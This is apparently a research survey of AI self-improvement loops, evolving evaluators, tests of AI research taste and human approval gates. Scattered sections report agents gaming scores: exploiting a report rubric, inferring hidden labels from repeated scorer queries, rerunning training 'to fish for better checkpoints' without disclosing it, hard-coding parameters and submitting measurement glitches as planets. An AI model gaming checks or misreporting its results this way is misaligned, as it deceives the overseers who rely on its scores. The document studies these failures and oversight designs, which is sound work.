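The main baseline, HGM-H, combines the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search with the self-editing agents of *Hyperagents* and keeps its evaluators frozen. The table compares the best agents on material not used in either search.

| Task | Measure | Frozen evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | Tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% |
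| Polyglot (programming exercises) | Tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Paper writing | Acceptance by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8%, or 40.5% after a longer search |
| Proof writing | Mean grade out of 7 from three AI graders | 3.73 | 3.73, or 4.33 after a longer search |

The programming results come from one run of each system on a small number of tasks. DeepSWE's held-out set has 28 tasks, of which the two systems passed 23 and 21. On Polyglot, they differed by 3 tasks out of 166, though the evolving system also used fewer tokens.

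The evolving reviewer may have contributed little to the DeepSWE gain. The search replaced its code reviewer 11 times but found its best coder after the third replacement. Every reviewer before the last approved nearly all patches, including at least four fifths of those that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues concede that these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The gain could instead have come from edits to code that the coder and reviewer share, which made up 83% of the accepted code patches, or from chance.

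The last reviewer was better at telling passing patches from failing ones, but it was also much stricter. On 337 patches that it and an earlier reviewer both judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones and 47% of the passing ones, while the earlier reviewer accepted 85% and 89%.

The gain in paper writing is much larger, but no human reviewed the papers. One of the four AI reviewers was the evolving system's own. Without it, average acceptance was 42.0% for the evolving system's writer and 25.7% for the baseline's, so the advantage does not depend on that reviewer. However, the other three applied very different standards, accepting 1%, 12% and 64% of the baseline writer's papers.

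All four reviewers also ran on GPT-5.5, the same language model as the writers, and so may share some of its tastes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show how shared errors distort such a comparison. Let *b* be the amount by which the loop's own judge overrates a system, and *λ* the fraction of that error that the final grader shares. If the final grader has no other systematic error, then on average

$$\text{measured gain} - \text{true gain} = \lambda\,(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{initial}})$$

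If a writer raised its acceptance rate by 20 points by learning to exploit a reviewer's bias toward confident prose, a panel with half that bias would report a 10-point improvement that didn't exist. An anchor makes successive evaluators comparable, but not the papers they grade.

On proofs, the evolving system had no advantage with a similar amount of search. After a longer search, its prover scored 4.33, but the panel included the system's own grader. The other two graders gave it 4.03, compared with 3.60 for the baseline and 4.08 for a human-designed prover. With only 20 problems, none of these differences is reliable.

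The evidence for the evaluators is better, because they were tested on material that people had already graded. In a separate experiment, the full system's best proof grader agreed exactly with human grades 67.3% of the time. A control, in which the meta agent could improve the grader but the search never used the improved version as its judge, reached 65.7%. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the grader may have improved nearly as much when the search did not use it as the judge.

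Paper reviewing gives the clearest example of a ceiling. In an experiment with a cheaper model, a reviewer that never changed eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its verdicts could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one. When the program could replace the reviewer, the best reviewer's accuracy on the anchor was 91%, or 95% with the pool as well, compared with 78% for the fixed-reviewer run.

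In the main experiment, though, the search with a frozen evaluator found the more accurate reviewer, which agreed with 88% of human decisions on held-out papers, compared with 80% for the reviewer selected with the help of the pool. The pool served instead to even out acceptance rates. The baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones, while the pool produced a reviewer that accepted about 30% of each. Iacob and colleagues regard this as correcting a bias towards AI writing. That is plausible, but equal rates are right only if the two sets of papers were equally good. Here a rule people wrote in advance changed what counted as a better reviewer.

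### Ten examples as an anchor

The Red Queen anchors hold about a hundred examples each. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses far fewer. Its method, Double Ratchet, is for tasks without a reliable metric. One loop evolves the agent's skills by adding, revising and retiring them. A second loop evolves the metric that scores the results by combining small detectors that each check for one kind of flaw.

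The metric has to agree with a reference set of ten items. The loop also considers how much verdicts agree on unlabeled outputs, and it audits the metric against a second anchor that the metric loop never reads. The audit matters because a metric can match ten items by luck. If each verdict were yes or no, a metric that guessed at random would match all ten about once in a thousand tries, so a search through thousands of metrics would probably find one that did.

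Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the same skill loop under a trusted score and under the evolved metric. On programming, database queries and report writing, the evolved metric produced 88% to 110% of the improvement that the trusted score did on held-out tasks. Reports have no correct answer, so the trusted score for them was the best available rubric, which makes that comparison a weaker test.

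The evolved skills learned to game the report rubric. As with the DGM's missing markers, the loop's own score did not reveal the problem. An independent judge outside the loop did, and one detector fixed it. Another judge, which took the task into account, then preferred the new reports to the original agent's in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

### Rubrics that diagnose but do not select

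A loop can also revise its criteria without using them to decide which versions to keep. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, RuHarness, which improves the harness around a fixed language model. In each round, the system examines the agent's failed runs and turns recurring weaknesses into criteria. A judge that isn't shown whether a run succeeded marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable. Criteria that distinguish failures from successes gain priority, and those whose failures have stopped appearing become dormant. The system then uses the ten most useful criteria to propose up to three changes to the harness.

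The program accepts the best proposal only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks by more than 0.05. That score comes from the benchmark's own evaluators, which never change. A misleading rubric can therefore waste a round, but it can't raise a worse harness's score.

RuHarness raised one model's average score on held-out tasks in five fields from 44.2 to 53.7, while the best competing method reached 49.2. It raised a second model's score from 24.5 to 38.0, while the best competing method reached 32.7. Its lead was smaller on the tasks that had guided the changes, which suggests that the revised criteria mainly helped the improvements generalise.

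Other work tests the quality of evolved rubrics. *SkillCoach* (2026) compared rubrics with references that human annotators had written for 50 test cases, and found that evolution raised coverage of the key points from 71.6% to 83.7%. *DecoEvo* (2026) tested what happens when a system's scores influence the rubrics that produce them. Agreement with reference rubrics that the system never saw fell by 5 to 6 points when updates to the rubric writer depended on those scores, and rose by about 12 points when they did not. Agreement probably fell because the rubric writer dropped criteria that were hard to satisfy.

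### Weakening or removing the anchor

| System | What the loop can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DGM test for false reports | The agent's code, including the markers | The scoring function |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Task agents and evaluators | The anchor and the rule for replacing evaluators |
| Double Ratchet | Skills and the metric | Ten reference items and a second, hidden anchor |
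| RuHarness | The harness and its diagnostic criteria | The task score and the acceptance rule |

Of these systems, Double Ratchet provides the most direct evidence that the anchor matters. When the researchers removed the safeguards that tied its metric to the anchor, the metric collapsed into a detector that gave no useful information about quality. It did not collapse when they instead removed the procedure for managing and retiring old components.

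Iacob and colleagues tested their system without replacement, erasure and the pool, but they never removed or weakened the anchor. They expect evaluators to drift if the anchor is weak, noisy or biased. A simple test would be to flip the verdicts on 10%, 20% and then 40% of the anchor papers, and have people grade the resulting writers' papers without knowing which run they came from. This would show how accurate the human verdicts need to be, and whether the loop improves the writing in the judgment of human readers.

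Training may not always need an external anchor. In *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, several agents criticise one another's solutions, and a critique earns a reward if it helps another agent improve its answer. Generation and judging improve together, with no external judge or ground truth in training. The method did better than earlier ones in which a model rewards itself, but the researchers still needed benchmarks as an outside measure to find out whether it had worked.

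This suggests that autonomy does trade off against verification, but less strictly than it first appears. An outside standard can govern the loop or only audit its result. Auditing leaves the loop more freedom, but a fault may go unnoticed until the end of the run, when later versions may already have built on it. If the work has no objective test, as with research papers, the audit needs people or a judge that people have reason to trust.

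The anchored systems also show that a loop may need little human judgement once it is running. The paper-writing run had a budget of 12,288 evaluations, and only 100 human decisions governed the choice of reviewer, though these could affect everything the writer learned from it. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reserve the term *open-ended* recursive self-improvement for loops that also change their own criteria or machinery of improvement and have no fixed external anchor. By that definition, the Red Queen Gödel Machine is still bounded, and a version without the anchor would be open-ended even if its reviewer ended up accepting every paper.

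## Tests of whether AI can choose research directions

People chose the problem in all of these experiments, regardless of what else the loop could rewrite, and they often supplied ideas for solving it. If an AI system could make those choices as well as people do, the loop would improve about as much without people. Otherwise, people would be contributing part of the improvement as well as setting its pace.

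Choosing research directions takes research taste, which includes at least three skills: picking the next experiment on a given problem, inventing a method, and deciding which problem is worth working on. A system could be good at one and poor at another. Several results from 2026 seem to conflict because they tested different skills.

### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic tested whether Claude models could choose better next steps than its own researchers had at moments when the researchers took a detour. It found 129 such moments in sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had used Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. Various Claude models saw the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred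 the step from Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

A model no better than the researcher would probably win more than half of these comparisons, because the researcher had gone wrong in every one. Nobody carried out the models' proposals, so the judge compared a step known to have turned out badly with an untested one. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like, and uses the human choice mainly as a fixed baseline for comparing models.

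In a control set of 127 moments where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestions 64% of the time when the researcher was about to go wrong and 20% of the time otherwise, researchers would have to go wrong at about two thirds of all decisions for the model to be preferred in half of them. The model could still be valuable as a second opinion if someone could tell its good advice from its bad advice before acting on it.

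*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models by running the experiments they propose. It has eight unpublished AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU) or 120 hours have passed. The Coder is always Opus 4.8, so a Researcher can't gain from being a better programmer.

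Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same Coder and budget, and the better or best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is the compute multiplier,

$$m = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needs to reach score } s}{\text{GPU hours the model needs to reach score } s}$$

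where *s* is the final score of whichever of the two did worse. If a model needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved with the full 40, *m* is 2.

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The baseline was demanding because it set the model's average over six runs per task against the best expert attempt. But the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, as many researchers now would. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

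The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have therefore become much faster at reaching an expert's result, but the quality of their final results has improved more slowly.

This skill seems to depend partly on a score that people supply. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation data, and told the Researcher only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could still see their scores, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people who had no score either. Both models built their own test sets in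 almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data similar to what it guessed the hidden data to be, whereas Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than noise. In the strongest human attempts, the expert first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It did well anyway, perhaps because the tasks had low-noise scores that usually took less than ten minutes to compute. On problems like these, replacing the person who picks the next experiment would probably not make the results much worse and might speed up the work.

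### Inventing a method

Choosing experiments well didn't lead the models to new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions from TasteVal by how much they departed from the published literature. Most of the successful ones combined known components, and some changed a component. None contained a new component, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% changed one. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little for anyone to invent something, or to make it worth trying.

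Prime Intellect, an AI company, found the same when models without internet access competed to make training more efficient. The models differed a lot in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

Anthropic's project on weak models supervising strong ones gave agents more time. It stands in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small language model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a larger model learns from the labels. The question is how to train the larger model so that it ends up better than its teacher. The measure is the performance gap recovered,

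$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

where *s* is the larger model's score, *s*<sub>weak</sub> the teacher's, and *s*<sub>ceiling</sub> the score the larger model reaches when it trains on correct labels.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 for about $18,000. Their methods used familiar ingredients, often in unusual combinations. One method involved finding a direction inside the larger model that separated true from false answers, giving more weight to examples where that direction agreed with the teacher, and then adjusting the model by random search.

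The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 exaggerates the agents' advantage. The researchers spent only a week tuning other people's methods, while the agents spent 800 hours and were free to invent their own. The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the server that computed the PGR, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method still did well on new data, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made programming performance worse.

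Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but its PGR in the technical report was 0.78, well below the best. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't adapt the method well, so this failed transfer is weak evidence about whether the other methods would transfer. It does suggest that the agents had exploited features of the small models and the data they were given.

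The researchers gave each agent the problem, the measure and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. When they repeated the experiment without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline. The agents therefore kept up to about 60% of their lead over the researchers. In preliminary runs, agents given more detailed guidance, in the form of a fixed workflow, did worse than agents with no fixed workflow, because they couldn't run a small test of a doubtful assumption before committing to a full experiment.

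The hints may have helped only by making the agents work in different directions. Assigning types of method at random from a list would have done that too, and comparing the two approaches would show whether the human choice of directions mattered or only their variety. Wen and colleagues lean towards variety. They had expected many of the directions to fail, but the agents succeeded in them anyway, so the researchers' sense of what was promising was not very reliable here. Anthropic suggests that enough inexpensive attempts might make up for a lack of taste.

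That works only if the score can be trusted, and the agents repeatedly gamed it. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the resulting PGR to work out which label was right. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, but they caught and disqualified them. The agents could do without human judgment about which methods to try partly because people were still checking which high scores were legitimate.

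### A harder human yardstick

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI, describes a tougher test called InnovationEval, in which an agent has to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it has never seen. The human method, SDPO, came from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model attempting a programming problem learns only from whether its solution passed. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as the error message, so that the model can learn what went wrong.

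GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and it seems to have copied earlier methods. Epoch AI put Fable 5's gain at 2%, and Owen and Bye count it as no improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither agent made the reruns' effect clear in its write-up. Someone had to check every claim, so the agents still needed people to judge their results.

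Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, also failed to match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the method without naming it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 failed to match SDPO even when it had the full text of the paper. If an agent can't get a method to work when given a description of it, its failure to invent one is hard to interpret.

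InnovationEval has so far used only one human method, SDPO, which was a published success. Many human teams presumably tried to improve the same kind of training and found nothing worth publishing. To show that people are better at inventing methods, we would need to know how often a human team with 3,000 GPU hours and the same instructions would produce something as good as SDPO. The test is still a fair way to measure whether an agent could have supplied this particular advance if its inventors had not, and the two agents tested could not.

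Different standards of comparison probably explain much of the apparent conflict between InnovationEval and the weak-to-strong project. In the weak-to-strong project, agents competed against the results of a week of tuning on a problem with a lot of room for improvement. In InnovationEval, they started from a method that was already strong and competed against the best idea from a research paper.

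### Questions without a score

Researchers often have no score to optimize. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data that doesn't fit its assumptions. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own model calls, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper on the conference's scale of 1 to 6.

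The authors gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with little help, and the authors thought their first hypotheses were reasonable and close to the authors' own early ideas. But the agents then tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them when the results were weak, and moved on to less ambitious ones. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, argued that no good detector of this type existed, and spent the remaining days defending that conclusion. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

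The agents consulted AI reviewers throughout, and these reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither abandoned its project and started again, which Kirgis and colleagues describe as a failure to backtrack.

The model's age does not seem to explain this result, because Opus 4.8 also took part in TasteVal and was roughly level with the best expert attempts, with a compute multiplier of 0.84 (confidence interval 0.45 to 1.78). Nearly the same system could choose experiments like an expert when a score guided it, but chose poorly when it had to decide for itself what would count as progress. The TasteVal runs with a hidden score provide weaker evidence of the same pattern.

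The evidence from these two papers has several weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Some of the study's designers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they point out. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness had most of the same problems, although that agent spent its whole budget in about two days and did find realistic data. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models. They did not use Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. That limit may also have lowered the model's result in InnovationEval.

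### Deciding which problem deserves work

The table shows which skills each test required. TASTE, in the last row, is a separate benchmark from TasteVal.

| Test | Next experiment | New method | Choice of problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research detours | Yes | No | No | Judge preferred the model's step 64% of the time, where the researcher had gone wrong |
| TasteVal | Yes | Possible, but not required | No | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |
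| Weak-to-strong project | Yes | Yes | No | 97% of the gap recovered, against 23% for two researchers |
| InnovationEval | Yes | Yes | No | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |
| Unpublished NeurIPS questions | Yes, without a score | Yes | No | Original authors rejected both papers |
| TASTE | No | No | Partly | Best model agreed with researchers' choices 60% of the time |

TASTE is the only test that comes close to measuring how well AI chooses research problems. Anthropic built it from AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers compared proposals in pairs and discussed their disagreements, and the benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which they reached a confident view. A model has to pick the proposal they preferred in each pair. Other researchers would agree with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time,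 compared with 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the sampling error is about 5 points, so Fable 5 was probably slightly better than chance.

A higher score on TASTE would show that a model shares researchers' preferences, not that it can tell which research will pay off. Those preferences may not be a good guide. Before the discussions and filtering, the labels matched other researchers' choices of which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Such low agreement suggests either that the proposals were too similar or that human judgement contributes less at this step than people assume.

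In practice, people still choose the research directions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for its agents to work on because it has a single, objective measure of success, which most problems in the field lack. Recognising that a problem suits automation is itself part of choosing a research direction, and how much it contributed to the agents' success is unknown. In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy, so people had again defined the problem and the measure.

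A laboratory could test whether an agent can choose research directions by having it and a group of researchers separately rank the same fifty proposals. The laboratory would then fund some of the proposals at random, since otherwise it would learn only about projects that somebody had already favoured. A year or two later, it would check which ranking had better predicted the useful results. The test would be slow and expensive, and the laboratory would have to define "useful" in advance. An agent could predict very well which projects will succeed and still depend on people for that definition.

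## Human approval of changes in working systems

Even if agents one day choose their own research problems, people could keep the right to refuse the agents' output at the acceptance gate. Gates differ mainly in how many changes a person reviews, and when.

In the strictest arrangement, a person reads every change before it takes effect, which takes more time the more changes there are. In a sampled audit, changes take effect at once and a person later reads a random few. If the auditor reads a share *f* of them, the chance of finding at least one of *m* faulty changes is

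$$1-(1-f)^m$$

An auditor who reads a random 5% of changes has a 5% chance of finding a single faulty one, but a 90% chance of finding at least one if there are 45. Sampling will therefore usually reveal a fault that recurs across many changes, but is unlikely to catch one that occurs only once.

A third arrangement uses a rule to handle ordinary changes and sends only the exceptions to a person. This works if someone has correctly defined in advance what counts as an exception. The loop can also run unattended, with people deciding only whether to deploy the result.

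Companies could also apply a gate to whole generations of models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each company would adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly trained model predicts text, and commit not to cross a limit until the company was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from later reinforcement learning, so a model could stay within a pretraining-loss limit and still become much more capable.

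### The Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* describes a research agent that one person ran from a laptop and a cloud account in October 2026. The system has a gate of the third type. Its kernel, which the agent cannot write to, contains the scorers, the gate, the archive and the budget. Anything that would let the agent change its own grade belongs in the kernel. The genome contains what the agent may change, including its prompts, its tools, a playbook of lessons, and the procedure by which it proposes edits.

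Each proposed edit comes with a statement of the fault it should fix and the tasks it should improve. The kernel then tests the edited version on five small programming tasks, divided into two sets, such as parsing a data file or colouring a graph. The gate compares the edited version with the incumbent, the version currently in use. It allows the score to fall by up to 0.03 and the cost to rise to 1.5 times the incumbent's, and score gains of up to 0.3 need no human review.

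Only one change that the system devised itself reached this gate. The system read the notes from 16 earlier runs and wrote four lessons into its playbook, one of which was to avoid repeating searches that had already failed. With these lessons, it scored 0.944 on the first set of tasks, against 0.927 for the incumbent, and both versions scored 1.000 on the second. But the lessons made the agent run more experiments, which raised the cost of the test from $2.72 to $5.50, and the kernel rejected the change. Each task was run only once, so the gain of 0.017 could easily have been chance. *Infinity Machine* leaves humans to judge whether such a gain would be worth twice the cost.

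The human part of this gate was never used, and with this incumbent it could not have been. Scores can't exceed 1, so the largest possible gain was 0.073 overall and about 0.22 on any single task, both below the threshold of 0.3. That threshold could be reached only with harder tasks or a weaker incumbent.

### Why a large gain is suspect

The same system worked on outside problems, where some of its largest gains came from faults in the scoring. One problem was to find the smallest neural network that can add two ten-digit numbers. An agent cut the number of parameters from five to one in two and a half minutes by moving four of them into the program as constants. On another problem, agents searched telescope data for planets and submitted glitches in the measurements as planets. When a stricter referee rescored one of their catalogues, the score fell from 94.5 to 30.5. Of the 39 runs that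 beat their starting point, 8 got some or all of their gain from scoring faults that the operator later fixed.

Suppose that 5% of candidates exploit a fault in the scorer, and that half of these gain more than 0.3, while only one honest candidate in 500 does. About 93% of the gains above 0.3 will then be exploits. Real improvements are usually small because they come from solving the problem slightly better, whereas an exploit can reach the maximum score immediately.

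Some large gains are real. When the system redesigned part of a computer chip, both agents in the first round more than halved its energy use. Reviewing such a gain only causes some delay. A more serious weakness of the threshold is that it misses modest exploits. An agent that gained 0.1 by cheating, three times in a row, would never trigger a review. Agents' own reports can also reveal gaming. In two of the four incidents, the agents had described the exploit in their reports before the operator noticed it in the scores.

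### Statistical rules instead of a reviewer

Most systems in earlier experiments used an automatic rule where the Infinity Machine might have called for a human decision. These rules vary widely in strictness.

| System | What a change must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Leave an agent that runs and can still edit code |
| Infinity Machine | Lose no more than 0.03 on either set of tasks, at no more than 1.5 times the cost |
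| RuHarness | Raise the validation score by more than 0.05 |
| AIDE² | Beat the best grade so far on hidden data |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, for evaluators | Have a higher cautious estimate of accuracy than the current evaluator |

Any such rule has to allow for chance. If an agent solves half of 60 test problems and an edit has no effect on its ability, the difference between its scores before and after the edit has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, assuming chance affects the two tests independently. A rule that requires a gain of 5 points would accept this edit 29% of the time. With ten such edits, the chance of accepting at least one would be 97%. To accept a useless edit only 5% of the time, the rule would have to require a gain of 15 points, which would rule out most real improvements. More test problems or repeated runs reduce the noise, but they cost money.

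A person who saw only the two scores could do no better. But a human reviewer can also read the edit and notice that it can't possibly help, or that it helps for a bad reason.

Rules that compare each version only with the one before can also let a system drift. Under the Infinity Machine's cost limit, five accepted changes could each raise the cost by half, bringing it to 7.6 times its starting level. Scores might drift downwards in the same way, although the gate's minimum gain of zero may prevent this.

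*Infinity Machine* also replaced human approval of agent-written evaluators, which are more consequential than edits. Normally, such an evaluator stays inactive until a person approves it. In the system's autonomous mode, three checks replace the person. The kernel tests the evaluator on cases with known answers, a second agent tries to fool it, and after the search, another agent that never sees the evaluator independently checks the result.

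In the first of three autonomous runs, the second agent found that the record of 215 was out of date, since someone had already reached 223. In the second run, the task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent that wrote the task had reversed the scoring scale, so the record scored 0.455 and a better solution with 179 comparisons would have scored 0.364. All the checks missed this serious error because they tested whether the evaluator accepted valid solutions, not whether it ranked them correctly. The error did no harm because no agent found a solution with 179 comparisons. The operator had made the same mistake on the chip problem, but cancelled that session before any agent started.

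### Figures from AI companies

AI companies put far more changes through their approval processes than these experiments do. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This is the share of lines reaching production that a tracking system could attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the system misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not attributed to Claude include code that other software generated. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

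The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that the increase still implies researchers' output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but some of his colleagues disagree.

The fourfold gain that staff reported is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, who were asked how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The company expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. Such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and criticised its sample size and the framing of its questions. It also noted that people find it hard to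 give calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This estimate bears more directly on human selection. It relies on ratings by the company's own models, so it would be useful to know how often staff would have rated the same work differently. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

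OpenAI published its own account in 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed that it uses the abbreviation RSI, for recursive self-improvement, without explaining it. The idea has apparently become very familiar at OpenAI.

None of these figures measures how much selection people do. A line of code counts as Claude's whether an engineer studied it for an hour or approved it without reading it.

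### Review as a bottleneck

At Anthropic, an automated reviewer based on Claude now reads proposed changes before they can merge. The company tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The checks in use at the time had missed all of these bugs. The company doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code and only review it once Claude's code is as good as theirs. It warns that review will become the bottleneck if the engineers can't keep up. If reading other people's code took a tenth of an engineer's day in 2024, reading eight times as much with the same care would take four fifths of the day.

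Evidence from outside the company points to less of a constraint. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and that there was no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration within a year. The estimate of the pace is rough and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

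Human review could be a bottleneck now but not next year, if the company hands more of it to the automated reviewer. That would remove the delay by removing human selection. Whether anything else would be lost depends on what the human reviewers contributed.

### Measuring what a gate contributes

Information theory gives an upper limit. If a gate makes *n* independent yes-or-no decisions and accepts a share *q* of the changes, its decisions carry at most

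$$n\left[-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)\right]$$

bits of selection. One bit is what a single decision carries when yes and no are equally likely. The table applies the formula to 200 decisions.

| Share accepted | Changes refused | Most the gate can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 200 bits |
| 80% | 40 | 144 bits |
| 95% | 10 | 57 bits |
| 99% | 2 | 16 bits |
| 100% | 0 | 0 bits |

Acceptance rates are available for some automatic gates. AIDE² accepted seven of about 100 candidate rewrites, so its gate's decisions carried at most about 37 bits of information. Anthropic's essay doesn't include the rate at which human reviewers refuse changes. Its closest figure is the success rate for whole coding sessions, which reached 76% on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success if another Claude model judged that Claude had clearly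 done the task without needing correction.

The limit doesn't measure whether the decisions were good. A reviewer who approved changes by tossing a coin would reach the full 200 bits. A better measure is how much information a decision gives about the quality of the change. If 5% of changes are faulty, and a reviewer rejects half of those and enough good ones to bring the acceptance rate to 95%, then 200 decisions carry 57 bits, of which only about 14 concern quality. If an automated reviewer has already flagged the same faults, the person adds even less, and possibly nothing.

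A laboratory could measure the human reviewer's contribution directly by running three versions of the loop from the same starting point. In the first, a person would approve or refuse changes. In the second, only the automated reviewer would do so. The third would refuse changes at random, as often as the person did. If the version with the person did no better on hidden tasks than the one with random refusals, the person's judgement would have added nothing measurable. But with only ten refusals in 200 changes, it would take many runs to detect a difference. An easier method is to run the refused changes in an isolated copy of the system and see whether they do harm.

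### Automation bias

A high acceptance rate can mean that the changes are good or that the reviewer has stopped checking them. One cause of lax review is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, and to miss problems the system didn't point out. A reviewer who sees that a change has passed an automated check faces this risk, and each good change they approve gives them another reason to read the next one less carefully.

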